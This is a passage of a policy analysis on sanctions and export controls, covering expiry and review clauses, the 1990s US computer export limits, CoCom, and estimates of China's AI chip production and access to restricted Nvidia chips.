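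The United States imposes the most sanctions but is the least likely to include expiry dates or review provisions. Of the 150 US cases in the 2019 GIGA data, only 5 percent (about eight) had an expiry date and around 10 percent (about 15) had a review provision. Most UN cases included both a review provision and clear requirements for easing or lifting the sanctions.

Whether the UN sets an end date for sanctions depends partly on their subject. The law professor Kristen Boon writes in *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (The Global Observatory) that the Security Council tends to set limits of 12 to 18 months when trying to manage a conflict, and to set no end date for sanctions over terrorism, nuclear proliferation and international security. Some governments have strongly opposed time limits because they want to keep indefinite pressure on the target.

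### Termination requirements have the best evidence

Attia and Grauvogel find that sanctions with clearly stated termination requirements are shorter. In a thesis, Hedman used all 245 US sanctions regimes in the same dataset to test whether such clauses also make sanctions more successful. Clear termination requirements raised the likelihood of success, especially for new sanctions. Review provisions seemed to lower it, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Expiry dates and oversight bodies had no significant effect.

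There is a plausible mechanism for the first result. A clear condition tells the target what it will gain and what it has to do, and it makes it harder for the sender to add new demands later. Kilcrease compares 20 US campaigns of economic pressure, including tariffs and export controls, and her ratings point the same way:

| Link between relief and the target's conduct | Success | Mixed | Failure |
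|---|---|---|---|
| Sender negotiated relief in return for changed conduct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial link | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| No link | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The three successes in the top row are South Africa and two separate campaigns against Libya. The only success without any link is the control on AI chips, which is meant to deny the target chips and does not depend on a bargain with it.

These are one expert's judgements of 20 cases, and the causation can run the other way. Senders negotiate relief when the target is ready to concede, so successful campaigns will tend to end up in the top row whatever their design. The statistical studies have a similar problem, because simple demands, such as a return to civilian rule after a coup, are easy to write as clear conditions and also tend to produce short sanctions.

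Sanctions need goals that are attainable as well as clear, as GIGA recommends. The Helms-Burton Act sets detailed conditions for ending the Cuban embargo, but Cuba's leaders could meet them only by leaving power, so they have no reason to comply.

The results on expiry dates and reviews are much weaker evidence. If about 5 percent of the 245 regimes in Hedman's thesis had expiry dates, the result rests on roughly a dozen cases, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The negative result for reviews may arise because senders include reviews when they expect a long dispute.

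Attia and Grauvogel find that monitoring bodies lengthen sanctions, while Cilizoglu finds that successful monitoring helps to end them. These findings are compatible if the first concerns whether a monitoring body exists and the second concerns whether it works. A panel of experts can exist for years without being able to establish what the target is doing. The inspectors in Iran could establish what Iran was doing, and Iran was also offered substantial sanctions relief.

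### The EU's six-monthly votes on Russia

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia, which began in July 2014, are the most prominent sanctions with an expiry date. After the first year, EU governments renewed them for six months at a time.

Because EU governments must agree unanimously on sanctions, an expiry date reverses the veto. If a sanction has no end date, any government can prevent the others from lifting it. If it has one, any government can end it by refusing to renew. A simple calculation shows how much this should matter. Suppose that each of the 27 governments independently favours keeping the sanctions with probability p. The chances at any one vote are then:

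Renewal of a sanction that is about to expire: p²⁷

Removal of a sanction with no end date: (1 − p)²⁷

If each government has a 99 percent chance of favouring the sanctions, renewal still succeeds only 76 percent of the time, and the chance of 20 renewals in a row is less than half a percent. If each government is equally likely to favour or oppose the sanctions, the chance of removing a sanction with no end date is about one in 134 million.

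The EU has renewed the economic sanctions more than 20 times without a failure, so governments do not vote independently. A reluctant government can gain more by bargaining with its vote than by using it to end the sanctions. Hungary has bargained this way several times. In January 2025 it agreed to a renewal after the European Commission gave assurances about energy supplies, and in March it secured the removal of several people from the separate list of sanctioned individuals.

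EU leaders also used the wrong test when renewing the sanctions. From March 2015, they set a clear condition for ending the economic sanctions, which was full implementation of the Minsk agreements meant to stop the fighting in eastern Ukraine. For almost seven years, they asked at each renewal whether Russia was carrying out the agreements, found that it was not, and extended the sanctions. That test is reasonable for deciding whether a target has earned relief, but it makes the target's refusal a reason to continue, so leaders would keep renewing a sanction that had no effect.

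Supporters of the sanctions still took the risk of a failed renewal seriously. In December 2025 EU governments used an emergency economic power, which needs only a qualified majority, to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen, the measure they most wanted to protect, without a vote every six months. Their decision suggests that expiry dates do constrain governments that impose sanctions, even if none of the votes has ended the sanctions.

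### When renewal becomes routine

An expiry date constrains a government much less if one person can renew the measure. Under US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice to continue it. Presidents have renewed the 1979 Iran emergency every year. GIGA's figure of 5 percent evidently leaves out this yearly lapse, which comes from a general statute and not from the individual decisions. Counting it would mean that most US sanctions under emergency powers have an expiry date, yet these sanctions are among the longest-lasting in the world.

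Governments can also renew sanctions as part of larger decisions, where the renewal gets little attention. The Caesar Act was due to expire in December 2024, five years after Congress passed it. Congress extended it to 2029 in the annual defence act, which President Biden signed about two weeks after Assad fled Syria. Negotiators had largely settled the text before his fall. The extension prolonged sanctions aimed at a government that no longer existed, and Congress took another year to repeal them.

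Still, some expiry dates do end sanctions. In 2003 Congress banned imports from Myanmar, then under military rule, and required itself to renew the ban every year. It did so until 2013, when it let the general ban lapse because the country was reforming. No member had to vote to lift a sanction on a government the army still dominated. An expiry date can therefore lower the political penalty for ending a sanction.

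These cases suggest that an expiry date is more likely to matter if several independent actors must agree to renew the measure and if they decide on it separately from other measures.

### The arms embargo on China, which has no review clause

European leaders declared an arms embargo on China in June 1989, after the Tiananmen Square massacre. The declaration has no expiry date or review provision. GIGA treats the embargo as a cautionary example, arguing that it formally continues partly because no one has to consider whether it is still useful.

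That is only part of the explanation. France and Germany campaigned to lift the embargo in 2004 and 2005, but gave up after the United States objected and China passed a law that threatened force against Taiwan. European leaders had considered ending the embargo and could not agree to do it. A review provision would probably have led to the same argument and the same result. An expiry date might well have ended the embargo, since a single government could have blocked its renewal, though governments that objected to renewing the Russia sanctions often gave way in the end.

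Governments may also have had sound reasons to keep the embargo. Lifting it would have looked like approval of China's conduct, and it does little harm to European exporters because it has almost no practical effect. Sanctions like this can last indefinitely without a review, and little is lost by leaving them in place.

### Whether design causes change

Governments choose whether to put expiry clauses in their sanctions, so a difference between sanctions with and without them may reflect the governments' intentions. A weakly committed government may prefer an expiry date because it expects to want a way out, and opponents of a sanction may accept it only with a time limit. In both cases the sanction would be more likely to end early even without the clause, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of weak commitment to the clause.

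The UN's record gives good reason to doubt that reviews and clear requirements by themselves make senders abandon failing sanctions. The UN uses both more than any other major sender, yet its sanctions lasted on average only a year less than those of the United States, and Caetano and colleagues find that UN sanctions are the least likely to end in capitulation. The UN's voting rules may hide some of the effect, because one permanent member can block the lifting of a sanction that has no end date.

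Researchers could learn more from sanctions whose clauses change while the dispute stays the same. The UN sanctions over Darfur, in western Sudan, might have been such a case. The Security Council widened them in 2005 without an end date. In 2014 Boon wrote that they had stalled, with no new names on the list since 2006 and little evidence that they had helped the victims, and she proposed an expiry date. The Council added one in March 2023, but civil war broke out the next month. The Council has renewed the sanctions since, but this doesn't show whether the expiry date made a difference, because almost any government would have kept an arms embargo during a civil war.

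The evidence suggests that a sanction's clauses rarely create the will to end it, but they can determine who must act, how often the question comes up and how politically difficult it is to stop. These clauses matter most when the sender is divided or indifferent, and least when its leaders are committed to the sanction.

### Kilcrease's proposal to define failure in advance

None of the three clauses directly requires an assessment of whether a sanction is failing. Kilcrease's April 2026 proposal would add that requirement. She wants US policymakers to set out three "theories" for each campaign. In a theory of victory, they would state the goal, explain how economic pressure is supposed to help achieve it and set conditions for success. In a theory of restraint, they would state what the United States will not do, for example because of the harm to civilians or to its own economy.

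A theory of failure sets the conditions under which policymakers will judge that a sanctions campaign is not working. The campaign may put little pressure on the target's economy, for instance because a third country supplies the banned goods, or it may do serious economic damage that has no political effect. Policymakers would then recalibrate the campaign, turn to other tools or reconsider the goal. Kilcrease also wants an annual review of every campaign against all three theories, with the option of ending it.

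The proposal would fix a weakness in the EU's votes on Russia, in which its refusal to comply always counts as a reason to continue sanctions. After some point, a target's refusal would count as evidence against the sanction. Officials would also choose the standard before they had spent years defending the policy.

A strict failure condition would be hard to apply, however, partly for reasons Kilcrease herself gives. She notes that stalemates with South Africa and Libya ended when conditions changed, and that the old sanctions then became valuable bargaining chips. This supports keeping entrenched sanctions even if new ones seem unlikely to achieve anything, since a strict failure condition might have ended the pressure on either country too soon. She also warns that lifting sanctions may teach targets to wait the United States out. Publishing the failure conditions would tell a target how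 long it had to wait, but a government that kept them secret could quietly change them.

The workload would also be large. Felbermayr and colleagues count US sanctions against 113 countries in 2023, so reviewing each country once a year would mean more than two reviews a week. Kilcrease says that policymakers can prioritize only a handful of campaigns. Reviews could easily become as routine as the yearly notices on national emergencies, particularly if sanctions continue by default. A review would be harder to ignore if the sanction had an expiry date, but her proposal does not make sanctions lapse.

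She would let either the administration or Congress require the reviews. A requirement in statute would be more durable, because a new president could drop one that a predecessor had imposed. Even a statute may not ensure the reviews happen. The law that makes US emergencies lapse each year also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end them, and Congress ignored that duty for more than four decades.

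## How earlier technology export controls were revised

An embargo on sugar covers the same goods in its fiftieth year as in its first. A limit on fast computers does not, because engineers keep making ordinary computers faster. Suppose that the speed of ordinary machines doubles every d months, and that a government sets its limit at k times that speed. Ordinary machines reach the limit after

T = d × log₂(k) months

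If computer speeds double every 18 months and the limit starts at eight times the speed of an ordinary computer, ordinary computers reach the limit after 54 months. Exporters then need licences for office equipment. The government can raise the limit, spend staff time licensing harmless goods, or tolerate exporters who ignore the rule.

Easing a sanction always reduces the pressure on the target, but raising a technology limit does so only when the limit rises faster than the technology. If the two rise at the same rate, the target remains as far from the best machines as before.

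US presidents raised the export limits on high-performance computers seven times between 1993 and 2002. Those limits are the closest precedent for today's limits on AI chips.

### Seven increases in the computer limit

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated using a method in *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Exporters worked out the speed of each arithmetic unit from the time it took to do one operation, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers, and combined the units. For example, a unit that did only fixed-point arithmetic and took 0.01 microseconds per addition had an unadjusted speed of 1 / (3 × 0.01), or about 33 MTOPS. Like the TPP that BIS now uses for chips, MTOPS measured what the hardware could do in theory.

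According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's study for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the Commerce Department set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992. In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed raising it to 2,000. It also raised the level at which less powerful computers needed a licence from 12.5 to about 194, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993). But the United States had agreed to coordinate supercomputer sales with Japan, the other main producer, and Japan would not accept a threshold above 1,500. The February 1994 rule set it at 1,500.

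In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system of computer export controls that sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, North Korea and a few others faced a near-total ban. Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. From January 1996, sellers needed a licence to supply civilian buyers there with machines above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), or military buyers with machines above 2,000. In 1997 Congress also required sellers to notify the government before shipping any computer above a set performance level to Tier 3.

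| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 (added by Congress) | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

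The lower limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 in January 2000. In August 2000 the government dropped the distinction and applied one limit to all buyers in Tier 3.

### The limit rose faster than the chips

The export control threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1993 to 190,000 in 2002, a 974-fold increase in a little over eight years, or a doubling about every ten months. This comparison is rough because the 1993 figure defined a supercomputer for sales to most of the world, while the 2002 figure applied to Tier 3. The civilian limit for Tier 3 is a better guide, and it rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average.

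The civilian limit stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the 30 months after July 1999.

Chip speeds rose much more slowly than the civilian limit in that period. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) predicted that companies would sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by about the start of 2000. Intel's Itanium chip, which prompted the increase of January 2002, was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. Chip speeds therefore rose 3.25-fold in two years, doubling about every 14 months, while the civilian limit rose more than 15-fold, from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. The limit went from about six times the rating of the newest chips to about 29 times, so the control loosened nearly fivefold relative to chip speeds. These figures compare only two chips, one of them designed for expensive servers, but a different choice of chips would probably not close so large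 a gap.

Buyers could also link many small machines into a cluster, which gave officials a reason to raise the limit faster than chip speeds rose. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence limit was 28,000. A month later, officials raised the limit to just above the top rating of those clusters.

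Without the increases, the old limits would soon have covered ordinary desktop computers. New desktops in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

### Congress made the president wait

Two illegal sales damaged confidence in the 1996 limits. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and an IBM subsidiary sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

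In November 1997 Congress required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the seller needed a licence. The president could raise the threshold, but had to wait six months after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect US security.

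The six-month wait before a new notice level took effect was long for this market, because chips became about 35 percent faster in that time at the pace of 2000 to 2002. In July 1999 the White House complained that the wait kept it from responding to rapid changes in technology, and asked Congress to cut it to one month. The notice level that Clinton announced in February 2000 took effect on 14 August, 11 days after the White House announced its replacement.

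In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. Clinton notified Congress of the 85,000 level on 18 January 2001, and it took effect on 20 March, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). Companies still wanted the notice system abolished. CCIA (2000), a computer industry association, had welcomed the February 2000 increase as only a "temporary reprieve". But the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

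### What evidence the government used

The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that 7,000-MTOPS computers would be by 1997. It based this on six factors, including price, size, ease of upgrading and the number of units sold, and assumed that nobody could keep track of a model after two years on open sale.

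GAO found no empirical evidence behind those conclusions. The researchers also had not assessed what China or Russia could do with such machines, because the government did not systematically collect the data. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when their own study put the uncontrollable level at least twice as high.

The disagreement was partly about what it means for a computer to be available. For the Stanford team, it meant that American companies sold too many machines to track. GAO asked whether Chinese or Russian buyers could get an equivalent from someone else, and found that they could not easily. Subsidiaries of US companies dominated foreign sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. A limit can therefore fail because too many of the machines that companies sell reach the target country, even when it has no other supplier.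 In that case, stricter enforcement might work better than raising the limit.

The justification for the 2002 increase was the weakest. The increase followed a letter from a coalition of computer companies, and the president predicted in his report that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available early that year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked with the ten companies named in the report and found only one, Unisys, making such a server. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign availability, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources. The old limit also blocked few sales. In 2001 Commerce approved 15 of the 16 licence applications it received for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

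Officials had some evidence that the computers had military value. Machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department study concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the market and their view of what they could control, rather than military uses, had determined the new limit.

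The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but maintained that clusters had made high-performance computing impossible to control. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single large machines. GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000 because of clusters, but it pointed out that clusters were harder to run without a vendor's software. State was probably right about the direction of the technology, but nobody had shown that 190,000 was the right figure or that January 2002 was the right time.

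### Why the measure lasted until 2006

The Stanford researchers had already called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2000 or 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies each recommended dropping it. MTOPS did not account for how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or how well its processors were connected, both of which affect real performance. It also measured each machine separately, although buyers could combine many of them.

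Replacing MTOPS was much harder than raising the limit because Congress had written the measure into the 1997 law and there was no obvious successor. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar countries drop MTOPS for computers, but the United States refused, partly because of that law. The State Department objected that a rival measure had the same faults and would favour some manufacturers' designs over others.

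In December 2005, the Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement called adjusted peak performance, which counted additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, 2006), more than ten years after the Stanford study. The new measure was still a theoretical speed, so it did not solve the problem of buyers linking uncontrolled machines.

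### CoCom's lists grew while its enforcement weakened

Revisions almost always raised the computer limits, which loosened the controls. CoCom, which coordinated Western controls from 1949 to 1994, tended to tighten them. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that governments kept adding items to CoCom's lists because civilian technology had military uses, US presidents used the controls to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress attacked officials who seemed lenient.

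In the late 1970s the Defense Department shifted its attention from products to manufacturing know-how and listed 15 broad areas of critical technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, and it still defended those controls in the 1980s, when anyone could buy one in a shop. An official who removed an item from the control list risked blame if it later appeared in a Soviet weapon and got little credit if nothing happened.

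Governments relaxed the rules through exceptions instead. A member could ask permission to sell a listed item if it had lost its military importance or was unlikely to have a military use. During the détente of the 1970s, members received thousands of exceptions a year. One let an American company sell the Soviet Union precision grinding machines for ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. Some members ignored the rules. Toshiba's machine-tool company had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but sold them after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviet Union used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

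Most estimates of the lead that CoCom preserved come from the US government. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to a US lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet purchases and theft had cut the US lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Neither estimate separates CoCom's effect from other causes, and department officials had an interest in both, since the first supported keeping the controls and the second supported tightening them.

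Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy itself was the main obstacle. Factory managers had to meet production quotas and gained little from adopting new methods, so the country struggled to use even the technology it obtained. This makes CoCom a doubtful precedent for controls on a country whose companies are good at absorbing technology.

### The Siberian pipeline

CoCom's worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred US companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, complained that she had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and the embargo had almost no effect on the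 Soviet Union.

Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982, five months after extending them, while Poland was still under martial law. He could act quickly because he had imposed the controls himself and because continued shipments from European ports showed that they were failing. He also said that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, which let him present the retreat as a gain.

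### Satellites and encryption

In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list, which meant the State Department licensed them under rules for weapons. Congress was responding to allegations that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. The rules also covered American parts in foreign satellites, which gave European manufacturers a reason to buy parts elsewhere.

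The US share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the fall to export controls, though market share figures alone cannot establish how much of it would have happened anyway. Lewis's *H200*, an essay on failed export controls, describes a plausible mechanism, in which the EU subsidised its own component makers and foreign manufacturers advertised products free of US arms rules.

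Satellite companies campaigned for years to reverse the change. In 2012 the Defense and State departments advised that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce's control. Congress gave the president permission in a law signed in January 2013, and the new rules took effect in 2014, about 15 years after the original change. The ban on exports to China stayed. By then market figures had shown the loss for most of a decade, but the president could not act on them without Congress.

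Export controls on encryption show how a fixed limit can hurt the seller. For much of the 1990s, American companies could readily export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. Testing them all takes nearly 13 days at a million keys a second and about three hours at 100 million. As computers became faster, the permitted software was worth less, while foreign competitors could sell stronger products.

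Software companies and privacy campaigners wanted the limits on encryption exports removed, while law enforcement and intelligence agencies wanted to keep them. The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control in 1996, then lifted most of the export limits in January 2000. Some members of Congress had introduced bills to force the change, but the administration could make it without a new law. Lewis argues that foreign companies were displacing American ones until the restrictions ended, and that American companies dominated afterwards. He gives no figures, and American software companies had many other advantages, so the evidence of lost sales is weaker than it is for satellites.

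### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American products for seven years. ZTE had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and Commerce concluded that it had then lied about disciplining the staff responsible. The company depended on American chips and suspended its main operations within weeks. President Trump intervened, and ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. Commerce lifted the ban in July, and some senators tried to restore it but failed.

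The US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List in May 2019. The department cited breaches of sanctions on Iran, but the administration also wanted to keep Huawei's equipment out of 5G networks around the world. Huawei has stayed on the list for more than seven years. It built base stations with older chips, and in 2023 it sold a phone containing an advanced chip made in China. American politicians treated the phone as proof that the controls had been too weak, not that they had failed and should end.

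The US ban on ZTE ended quickly because it worked and because ZTE could do something to satisfy the government. Huawei could not resolve its case with a fine, because the government objected to its position in the market. This difference fits the finding that sanctions with clear termination requirements tend to be shorter, although Huawei's size and importance to China would have made a settlement harder on any terms.

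### What made revision quick or slow

The cases differ most in how long a change took and who had to agree to it.

| Control | Time taken | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban | 3 months to lift | Commerce |
| Pipeline ban on foreign companies | 5 months to lift | President |
| Computer limit for Tier 3 | 5 to 45 months between increases | President, after notifying Congress from 1997 |
| MTOPS as the measure | Over 10 years from the Stanford criticism to replacement | US agencies and Wassenaar members, under a law that named MTOPS |
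| Satellites on the munitions list | About 15 years to reverse | Congress |
| Huawei listing | Still in force after 7 years | Commerce |

Controls that the executive branch could change alone were revised fastest, and those that Congress had written into law slowest. But having the authority to revise a control quickly did not make quick revision likely, since Commerce had the power to release Huawei as well as ZTE. The political climate also mattered. The longest gap between increases in the computer performance limits, from October 1995 to July 1999, coincided with the illegal sales and a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China.

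Scheduled reviews may have helped get the limits revised. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (October 1995), officials expected in 1993 to review the limits within 18 to 24 months, and they did. In July 1999 the White House promised a review every six months, and three increases followed at intervals of five to seven months. The promise did not bind the next president, who took a year to make one more increase. The limit for Tier 3 then stayed at 190,000 until the measure changed in 2006.

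Commercial interests mostly pushed for looser controls, and all seven revisions loosened them. Computer makers could name the products and sales that a limit threatened, while the military value of a faster computer in China was uncertain and often secret. Congress tried to correct this imbalance by requiring a report on military uses and national security before each increase in the limits, but GAO found the reports it reviewed inadequate. The limits rose anyway because the law required the president to submit a justification and wait, but did not require the justification to be sound.

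## Whether the controls on AI chips are working

The officials who kept raising the computer limits around 2000 had done little research into what those limits achieved. AI chips have been studied much more. Several groups estimate how many chips Huawei makes, how many restricted chips reach China and how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, but they still disagree about whether the controls are working, partly because officials have given them at least four goals.

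### Four goals and a measure for each

BIS justified the first rules, in October 2022, mainly by the military uses of advanced computing. Officials also wanted the US to stay ahead in AI generally. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) describes the aim as maximising the US advantage by making it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, another stated purpose was to keep China from building a chip industry that could compete at the most advanced level. The Trump administration has added the commercial goal of getting other countries to build their AI on American chips and software.

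| Goal | Measure | What else moves the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow China's military AI | Chinese military systems that depend on restricted chips | Unknown, because outsiders cannot observe the measure |
| Keep a US lead in AI | Months by which Chinese models trail the best US ones | Better training methods, copying from US models, the pace of US companies |
| Slow Chinese chipmaking | Output of AI chips, and how densely factories can pack transistors | Chinese subsidies, growth in Nvidia's own output |
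| Keep foreign markets on US technology | US companies' share of AI chip sales | Chinese limits on buying US chips |

The military goal has the firmest basis in law, but the evidence on whether it is being met is the weakest. A shortage of chips across China may not reach its armed forces, because the government can supply them first and many military systems need far less computing than a chatbot with millions of users. The figures for the other three goals are therefore poor evidence about this one.

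### Chinese output is a few percent of American output

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert chip counts into equivalents of an Nvidia model, usually the H100 from 2022 or the newer B300.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's AI chip output will be 1 to 2 percent of US production in 2026, after 1 to 4 percent in 2025. The Hudson Institute quotes the numbers behind the 2026 estimate: about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei. The research group Epoch AI has a higher estimate. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent.

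When both estimates are converted to H100s, they differ almost entirely on Huawei. A B300 can do 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, about 3.4 times that of an H100. At that ratio, the Institute for Progress figure for the United States equals about 23.5 million H100s, almost the same as Epoch's figure for Nvidia. The Institute's range for Huawei equals 210,000 to 550,000 H100s, well below Epoch's 880,000.

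Memory probably explains much of the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and China makes little of it. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, and that more than a quarter use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM.

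Other estimates of Chinese capacity are higher. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese HBM production in 2026 is enough for about 600,000 chips as powerful as the H100, whereas Epoch estimates that it is enough for about 240,000 chips of half that power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. SMIC could produce tens of millions of processors a year if it gave all of that capacity to Huawei. But processors need memory to work as AI chips, and McGuire notes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make as many as 1.5 million processors in 2025 and finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

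Forecasts of Huawei's output have tended to be too low. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire modelled 800,000 as a very aggressive case, and Epoch now estimates that Huawei made that many, though many of them contained foreign processors and memory. McGuire calculated that 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power for the year.

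### Diverted and rented chips narrow the gap

Chinese companies also use American chips that the rules were meant to keep from them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The number of chips this represents depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip. Assuming two kilowatts, to allow for cooling and networking, gives 750,000 chips.

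Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which is three-quarters of what Huawei will make in all of 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) adds the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and concludes that diverted and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. All three estimates are uncertain. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources and sells the data, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling.

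Because of these chips, the gap in usable compute is much smaller than the gap in production. Nvidia is making about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei this year. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts the compute installed in the United States at six or seven times what Chinese companies can use. Many disputes about the size of the gap arise because one side quotes the first ratio and the other quotes the second.

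### Chipmaking without the most advanced machines

Chipmakers use light to print circuits on silicon, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which US and allied controls keep out of China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower, costs more and produces more defects.

By Epoch's figures, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold lead through 2030, because China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third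 as many working chips.

Defects also limit how large a chip can be. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Take an invented D of 0.2. A processor of 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two in Huawei's best chip of 2025, would work 26 percent of the time. One of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for 2026, would work 45 percent of the time, so each wafer would give about 70 percent more usable silicon. The smaller processor also does less, and Huawei's flagship for 2026 has a lower TPP than its predecessor. McGuire thinks this may show that Chinese factories are struggling. Epoch attributes it to yields, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the older processors and SMIC must now make most of the new ones. The two explanations are compatible.

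Chinese chipmaking is nevertheless improving, though it lacks lithography machines and memory, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, draws on an *American Affairs* analysis that found Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment far more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per unit of memory to triple over the same period, which would offset part of China's gain.

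### Huawei is taking the Chinese market

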